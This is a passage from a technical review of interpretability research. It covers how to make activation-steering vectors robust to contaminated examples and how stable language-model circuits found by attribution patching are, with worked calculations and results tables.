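These results are empirical, because Lee and Valiant's guarantee does not apply here. It assumes that all the examples come from one distribution, though that distribution may produce rare extreme values. Their theorem would also require tens of billions of examples even at its loosest settings, and they did not try to reduce its constants. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) replaces these constants with practical values, such as using half the examples for the rough centre.

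Most other robust estimators gave almost the same direction as the ordinary mean. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, removes examples that make the data vary suspiciously much in some directions. It was the most consistent method in Anderson and Phillips's tests on bell-shaped data, but it often found no outliers in the steering data. Anderson and colleagues suspect this is because the activations are not normally distributed and have more dimensions than there are examples. Increasing the training set to 8,068 pairs did not meaningfully change the results, so a lack of examples is not the whole explanation.

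### When good examples look like outliers

The Lee–Valiant estimator was less reliable when the unwanted behaviour resembled the wanted one. In one case, the researchers added power-seeking examples to the data for wealth-seeking, and the estimator wrongly treated the wealth-seeking examples as the outliers. The resulting direction was closer to power-seeking than the direction computed with the ordinary mean.

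A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how this can happen. Let $D$ be the distance between the average good example and the average contaminated one, and let $s_g^2$ and $s_c^2$ be the average squared distances of the good and contaminated examples from their own averages. If $\kappa$ is the ordinary mean, the average squared distances from $\kappa$ are

$$\text{good: } s_g^2+e^2D^2,\qquad \text{contaminated: } s_c^2+(1-e)^2D^2$$

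The contaminated examples are therefore farther away on average only if

$$(1-2e)\,D^2>s_g^2-s_c^2$$

Suppose that $e=0.3$, $s_g^2=10$ and $s_c^2=5$, so the contaminated examples are more alike than the good ones. For an opposed behaviour with $D^2=25$, the squared distances are 12.25 for good examples and 17.25 for contaminated ones, so the estimator mostly sets aside contaminated examples. For a similar behaviour with $D^2=4$, the squared distances are 10.36 for good examples and 6.96 for contaminated ones, so it mostly sets aside good examples. If the 160 farthest examples are all good, setting them aside raises the effective contamination from 30% to 36%.

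This can happen even when the contaminated examples aren't close to the good ones. Anderson and Phillips describe a tight cluster of outliers at the same distance from the true mean as ordinary data points. In 4,096 dimensions, points from a standard normal distribution are about 64 units from their mean. If 30% of the data sit in one cluster 64 units away, the ordinary mean moves about 19 units towards it. The good points are then about 67 units from the shifted mean, while the cluster is only about 45 units from it.

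An analyst can guard against this mistake by reading the examples that the estimator sets aside. If most of them clearly express the intended concept, the ordinary mean is the better choice.

### Amplifying features with a sparse autoencoder

Instead of looking for bad examples, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, look for informative features within the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The repair has four steps:

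1. Encode the activations of every example as feature strengths.
2. Score each feature by the difference between its average strengths in the two groups, divided by the sum of its variances within them.
3. Multiply the strengths of the $k$ highest-scoring features by a factor $m$, and leave the others unchanged.
4. Convert the features back into activations, add whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and compute the direction as usual.

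The method does not delete the noise. Because the conversion in step 4 only adds features together, the new difference of means is

$$v_{\text{new}}=v+(m-1)\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\Delta_j\,d_j$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference in feature $j$'s average strength and $d_j$ is its direction in the activations. Take the contaminated direction $(0.7,\,0.3)$ and suppose that each coordinate corresponds to one feature. Multiplying only the wanted feature by 10 gives $(7,\,0.3)$, less than 3 degrees from the correct direction. If the unwanted feature is also among the top $k$, the result is $(7,\,3)$, which is just as far off as before.

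The selection therefore has to separate the wanted feature from the unwanted one, and the score cannot do this when both distinguish the positive examples from the negative ones. An on-or-off feature that is active in 70% of the positive examples and none of the negative ones scores 3.3. A feature for an unwanted topic that is active in 90% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones scores 2.8. Zhao and colleagues selected at least 50 features, so they could easily have included both. The repair works better for features that vary within both groups than for a topic that is common in only one.

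The table shows how much steering increased the share of responses with the desired behaviour, in percentage points.

| Concept | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, repaired | Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | Gemma-2-2B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 8 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 12 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Positive product reviews | 38 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
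| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Zhao and colleagues report gains of 4 to 16 points for Llama, although the gain for corrigibility here is only 2. Directions from a linear classifier improved by 4 to 14 points. With 50 test prompts per concept, each response counts for 2 points, so a gain of 6 comes from three responses. The researchers also tried 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$ for Llama, which gave the repaired version extra chances to do well by luck. Political speech had the largest gain, but the relevance of its responses fell from 6.05 to 5.44 out of 10.

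To test whether the unselected features were noise, Zhao and colleagues amplified those features instead. Steering usually got worse, but sometimes worked about as well as before. They suggest that the autoencoder sometimes spreads a concept over several features, including some that the score does not select.

The repair also relies on the autoencoder's features reliably describing the text. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that small changes to the input, even replacing one word with a synonym, could substantially change which features were active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) explains that in autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features per input, a small change in feature strength can cause one feature to replace another. Averaging over hundreds of examples should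 even out much of this variation, so it is a bigger problem for interpreting a single text than for this repair.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's training run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that some features do not reappear after retraining with a new random seed, but that these unstable features lie in low-dimensional regions of activation space that do reappear. The features selected from two autoencoders could therefore differ and still produce similar directions, if they cover the same region. Comparing the repaired directions from two autoencoders would test this, but many models lack a second autoencoder.

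### Projecting out variation that other concepts share

Neither a robust mean nor a sparse autoencoder makes use of examples of other concepts. These can help, because a topic that varies widely among texts about other concepts is unlikely to be part of the wanted concept. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use this idea in an October 2026 method called contrastive covariance steering:

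1. Average the activations for each concept, then average these averages to get the grand mean $\mu_G$. The starting direction for the target concept $t$ is $\delta_t=\mu_t-\mu_G$.
2. For each concept $c$, compute a scatter matrix $S_c$, which describes how far its examples lie from the grand mean in every direction.
3. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight $r$, from the target's scatter:

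$$A_t=S_t-\frac{r}{|\mathcal N_t|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal N_t}S_c$$

4. Keep the $k$ perpendicular directions in which $A_t$ is largest, its leading eigenvectors, and project $\delta_t$ onto them.

Here $\mathcal N_t$ is the set of other concepts. The method needs labels for the concepts, but nobody has to label or even identify the unwanted topic.

To see how it works, let the first coordinate represent the concept and the second an unwanted topic. Suppose that the target's examples mostly share one topic, so that $\delta_t=(1,2)$ and the topic dominates the starting direction. Suppose also that the target's examples have variances of 1 and 0.5 around their own mean, and that the other concepts vary little in the first coordinate but widely across topics. With $r=1$,

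$$A_t=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&4.5\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&2\\2&-4.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Keeping one direction gives a vector proportional to $(1,\,0.30)$, so the topic component drops from twice the concept component to less than a third of it.

Xenos and colleagues tested the method with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. They sorted the training texts into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one in which about 90% of the texts came from a single topic. Another language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

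The unprojected direction $\delta_t$ scored 0.565 with the natural mix but only 0.306 with the skewed one. Projection raised the score on the skewed data to 0.543. An oracle that used the topic labels to remove the topic's direction scored 0.583, so projection achieved about 86% of the oracle's improvement. Projection also reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071. The projected vector still scored 12% lower with the skewed data than with the balanced data. The small remaining cosine suggests that little of this loss came from the topic itself. The rest may be due to having fewer kinds of text to learn from.

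In the full comparison, the method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. For Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.84 on AxBench, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary difference of means. Tuning $k$ and $r$ for each concept accounts for part of this lead, since using the same settings for every concept gave 0.70. For Llama-3.1-8B, tuning gave $r=0$ for anger, contempt and sadness, which removes the comparison with other concepts from $A_t$. Any improvement for those three concepts must therefore come from the grand mean or from keeping the target's own main directions.

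Better steering is only indirect evidence that a direction represents its concept. The researchers also passed each direction through the model's output layer to see which words it favours. For a concept about dates in computer code, the ordinary direction favoured "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the projected one favoured pieces of code for handling dates and times. This was one of two illustrative examples, so it doesn't show how often the improvement is this clear.

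Adding five to ten other concepts produced most of the benefit, and performance declined slightly when the number rose from 20 to 50. If some of these concepts are closely related to the target, as contempt is to anger, the projection may remove part of the target's signal. The method also needs enough examples of each concept to estimate the scatter.

### A confound in every example

The projection barely reduces an unwanted signal that varies little among the other concepts. In the example above, if their variance along the topic were 0.5 instead of 9, the result would be proportional to $(1,\,1.80)$, almost as contaminated as the original $(1,\,2)$.

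*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a confound that affects nearly every example in a task where the model decides whether one statement contradicts another or follows from it. A researcher might look for a correct-reasoning direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on contradictory pairs it gets right and those it gets wrong. But the model gets these pairs right by answering "contradiction" and almost always gets them wrong by answering "entailment". The difference therefore captures the preferred answer, and steering with it can simply change the label the model gives. A direction from principal component analysis, which finds where activations vary most, had the same problem. Steering with it reduced accuracy on true entailment pairs to 44.2%.

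A robust mean would not help here, because most of the examples have the confound and there are few outliers to remove. A sparse autoencoder could make the problem worse by amplifying the features for the two answers, because those features separate the groups almost perfectly. As one remedy, the paper proposes balancing the answers so that successes and failures each include "contradiction" and "entailment" equally often. The answer label then cancels out in the subtraction, but the researcher has to find enough examples of the rare combinations of answer and outcome.

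## Language-model circuits found with different prompts

A circuit is the small part of a network said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers find circuits, like concept directions, using a set of example prompts. A different set of prompts for the same task can produce a different circuit, and this sampling variation is the main source of noise here.

### From two prompts to a circuit

Suppose researchers want to know how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They pair a clean prompt, "The book on the table", with an altered one, "The books on the table". They choose a metric $M$ that should be high for the clean prompt and low for the altered one, such as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.

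Researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are mainly attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, and each edge carries one node's output to a later node. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. To measure an edge's effect directly, they run the clean prompt, replace the activation on that edge with its value from the altered prompt, and record the change in $M$. This takes a separate run for each edge on each prompt.

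Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between an edge's two activations by the gradient of $M$ at one of the prompts. The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared them with directly measured effects and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that EAP also shares the plain gradient's weakness in flat regions.

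Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov therefore borrowed the remedy from integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, which they introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient over $K$ points between the two prompts:

$$s_{\text{IG}}=\frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

Here $x^0$ is the altered prompt, $x^K$ is the clean one, and $a^k$ is the edge's activation at point $k$. If the activation has many entries, the method adds up their scores. Researchers then average each edge's score over all the prompt pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute averages. To test the circuit, they fix every edge outside it at its activation for the altered prompt and check whether the model still gives its usual answers.

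### The circuit as an estimate

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that an edge's average score is an estimate of its average effect over every prompt that could represent the task, since researchers have only a sample of those prompts. In GPT-2 small, even the directly measured effects varied widely across prompts, with a standard deviation that was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

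Because of the cut-off, small errors in these averages can determine whether an edge is included in the circuit. Suppose there is room for only one of two edges, whose scores have true averages of 1.00 and 0.95 and vary independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 prompts, the weaker edge is chosen in 36% of samples. With 10,000 prompts, it is almost never chosen.

To see how much whole circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. They used three tasks:

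- Subject–verb agreement, as in the example above.
- Indirect object identification, or IOI. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and John gives an apple to someone, the model should continue with "Mary".
- Greater-Than, where the model completes a range of years and the second year has to be later than the first.

The different prompts came from drawing 100 bootstrap samples, generating new prompts of the same kind, or paraphrasing. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

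| Change to the prompts | Error, all results | Overlap, all results | Error, same five cases | Overlap, same five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.440 | 0.561 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| New prompts | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.150 | 0.799 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The published averages in the first two columns of figures do not cover the same tasks in every row. The researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and the Llama circuits for that task had errors of about 0.75 to 0.80 under bootstrap. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's detailed results, use only the five combinations of model and task that all three rows share.

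Bootstrap still looks worst in the fair comparison. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new prompts. This is surprising, because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size. The sets of prompts probably differed in some other way, such as their size or content, so the table is weak evidence that circuits are more stable when prompts are reworded than when they are resampled.

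Overlap is also hard to interpret when circuits are small. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 0.75. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. Only one of their eight combinations passes, GPT-2 small on agreement, and its circuit under the standard settings is a single edge. The Llama circuits for agreement are moderately stable, with overlaps of 0.66 and 0.69, but their predictions differ from the full model's on most prompts.

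The circuit also depends on the method used to find it. For the instruction-trained Llama on Greater-Than, five ways of calculating and combining the scores produced circuits with the same error of 0.20, but the circuits' overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. When the researchers varied both data and method for GPT-2 small, they found 330 circuits that used 464 different edges. Only seven of these edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

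When the prompts change, a concept direction can change less than the circuit it is built from. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts for Gemma-2-2B fixed and replaced the contrasting prompts. On one task, the overlap between the circuits' edges fell to 0.07, but the steering vectors built from those circuits still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. For sycophancy, the circuit search failed completely when the contrasting prompts lacked the target prompts' multiple-choice format.

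### CEAP and the variation between prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Circuits change when researchers resample the prompts and when they rephrase them, and a single circuit can fit some prompts much better than others.

To reduce the first kind, they correct a weakness in EAP-IG. That method gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation changed at a constant rate between the two prompts. Their alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), weights each gradient by how much the activation actually changes at that step:

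$$s_{\text{CEAP}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Suppose the metric is $a_1^2+0.9\,a_2$, and let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the altered prompt to 1 at the clean one. The second activation grows steadily, $a_2=\alpha$, while the first grows slowly at first and then faster, $a_1=\alpha^2$. Replacing the first activation with its altered value lowers the metric by 1, and replacing the second lowers it by 0.9. With many small steps, EAP-IG gives scores of 0.67 and 0.9, wrongly ranking the second activation higher, while CEAP gives 1 and 0.9. Wu and colleagues prove that exact conductance always ranks the edges correctly when the metric is a sum of separate contributions, as it is here.

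For each task, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, and they tested four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across prompt sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. CEAP changes the attribution formula, so it can remove estimation error but not the real differences between prompts. Handling those differences requires more prompts or more carefully chosen ones.

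Wu and colleagues consider the variation in fit between prompts largely benign. They measure a circuit's unfaithfulness as

$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the metric from the altered prompt to the clean one. If the model's metric changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.4, $U$ is 0.2. If they change by 0.01 and 0.11, the gap is still 0.1, but $U$ is 10. In the experiments, the largest values of $U$ likewise came from prompts on which the model barely responded, and the absolute gap tended to be smaller there.

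They also explain that on prompts with a weak response, the effect spreads over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of it. Someone studying one of those prompts would still have an incomplete circuit.

### Whether paraphrasing changes the circuit

The two studies' results on rephrasing seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For the agreement task in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in Pythia-160M. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues, however, report an average overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing.

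Both results can be right, because one study compared circuits for single prompts and the other compared averages over sets of prompts. Suppose a model uses only edge 1 for one template and only edge 2 for another. Circuits for single prompts from different templates have an overlap of 0. But if half the prompts in every set come from each template, both edges get the same average score, and every set gives the same circuit, which contains both edges. A high overlap between averaged circuits therefore does not show that the model processes all the prompts in the same way. Wu and colleagues also found their clearest split in agreement, the task that the other study did not paraphrase.

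Whether different prompts produce different circuits also depends on how much the wording changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined circuits that language models use to rate text. In one task for Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits found before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by 74.9%, while circuits found from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%. This rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than switching to the other half of the data did.

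Larger changes to the prompts matter more. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made changes such as switching sentences from active to passive or adding a third person to the IOI story. They compared 136 pairs of such variants in three models with up to 8 billion parameters, and tested whether each variant's circuit was also faithful on the other variant. Both circuits were in 43 pairs, only one was in 86, and neither was in 7. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts, where 1 matches the full model, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

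Edge overlap barely predicted these results. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one and 0.45 for those that worked in neither. Random circuits of the same size would have an overlap of about 0.03. To know whether a circuit applies to new wording, researchers need to test it on that wording.

Averaging over mixed prompts can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with the questions about boxes and found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges came from at least one of these two circuits, so it combined two mechanisms while appearing to be one.

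Their correction calculates edge scores for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and averages the scores within each cluster to find a circuit. In four of the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the new circuits clearly divided the variants between them. Circuits from random groups did so in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering also relies on scores for single prompts, which are noisier than averages, and to cluster prompts within a task, the researchers had to supply the number of variants.

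### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep only the edges that recur when the prompts change. Their procedure resembles the certification of pixels by smoothing, but it deletes examples instead of adding noise to an image:

1. Delete each prompt independently with probability $p$.
2. Find a circuit from the remaining prompts with any existing method, such as EAP-IG.
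3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. Certify an edge as part of the circuit if its probability of being included is above a threshold $\tau$, and as outside it if its probability of being excluded is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which leaves the edge out.

The guarantee covers up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts. The formula follows from a short argument. A changed prompt can affect a run only if the run keeps it, and a run deletes all $r$ changed prompts with probability $p^r$. The changes can therefore lower an edge's share of the votes by at most $1-p^r$. As long as $p^r$ is at least $1.5-\tau$, a share above $\tau$ stays above one half. With $p=0.95$ and $\tau=0.9$, this holds for up to nine changes.

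The main language experiments used GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts to find each circuit and 100 for each test. The harder tests added distracting text. The table shows each method's circuit at its highest accuracy.

| Task and test | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Accuracy, certified | Edges kept, EAP-IG | Edges kept, certified | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 30% | 12.9% | 9 |
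| IOI, distracting text | 99% | 100% | 80% | 48.7% | 8 |
| Longer IOI prompts | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12.5% | 42 |
| Longer IOI prompts, distracting text | 85% | 91% | 30% | 29.7% | 42 |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1.0% | 50 |
| Greater-Than, distracting text | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0.8% | 59 |

The certified circuits are smaller and at least as accurate, but the comparison favours them somewhat because the researchers tried nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ and reported the most accurate one for each task and test. The gain from 85% to 91% comes from only six prompts. The certified circuits are also still too large for a person to read a mechanism from them easily. The one for IOI has about 4,200 edges, whereas the IOI circuits of Méloux and colleagues for the same model had about 20, with an error of roughly 0.11.

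In the image classifier ResNet-101, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet from 83% to 95% with about half as many channels. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits reached 94%, compared with 7% for the full network. However, the researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%. The gains nearly disappeared for the transformer ViT-B/16, where the two methods' best accuracies differed by at most about two points.

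The proof shows only that the majority of votes stays on the same side after $r$ changes, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that a certified decision stays the same. Suppose the search includes an edge unless a run contains a certain unusual kind of prompt. If someone adds nine such prompts and $p=0.95$, 63% of runs contain none of them. The majority still includes the edge, but a new certification with $\tau=0.9$ would abstain and leave the edge out.

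The meaning of the largest guarantees depends on how the program handles runs that delete every prompt. With $p=0.99$ and 100 prompts, a run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none. If an empty set gave an empty circuit, no edge could appear in more than 63% of runs, too few for any threshold in the study. If the program instead kept at least one prompt in every run, it would break the proof's assumption that prompts are deleted independently. Stability against 59 changes is also not obviously desirable, since a circuit should change if prompts for another task replace 59 of the 100.

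Certification also leaves out some important edges. If half the prompts use one template and half use another, edges specific to either template may appear in too few runs to pass the threshold. The certified circuit then contains only the edges that both templates share, which may not be enough to explain the behaviour on either. Random deletion, like a bootstrap, cannot expose a flaw that every prompt shares. Anani and colleagues have not yet tested the method on larger language models.

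### Circuits in random networks

A high overlap or a certificate doesn't show that a circuit reflects anything the model has learned. Even an untrained network with random weights would produce a stable circuit. Each edge has a fixed average effect over the prompts, so with enough prompts the strongest edges are the same in every sample.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux, Portet, Peyrard and others, is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper cites similar results in AI, where saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

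The authors argue that an explanation is a statistical estimate and needs a measure of uncertainty and a null model, a comparison case without the mechanism in question. Their basic test has three steps:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the explanation fits, $T_{\text{obs}}$. For a circuit, this could be its faithfulness.
2. Apply the same method to $B$ copies of the network with random weights, and record the fit $T_b$ for each.
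3. Calculate

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01, which means that the trained network's explanation fits better than all the others.

The paper's experiments used probes, which are simple models that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. They therefore do not measure how often circuit searches fail the test. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the language model BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random versions. In Pythia-160M, the initial word representations explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of named places, and they still explained about 38% after passing through random layers.

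The test measures how much training has added. The information can be present even when the test fails, because a random network also receives the words and a probe can use whatever survives the random layers. The choice of null model matters because randomising every weight gives a different comparison from keeping the trained word representations and randomising only the layers above them.

A circuit can also pass the test without being the only correct one. In an example from the paper, two nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only $A$ or only $B$ reproduces every output. A search that always chooses $A$ will give a perfectly stable result but miss half of the mechanism. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help, because both are the same size.

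Further interventions can identify the correct circuit in this case. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0. The corresponding test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, which leaves the one that contains both nodes. In a large language model, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, so the paper recommends reporting every circuit that fits equally well.
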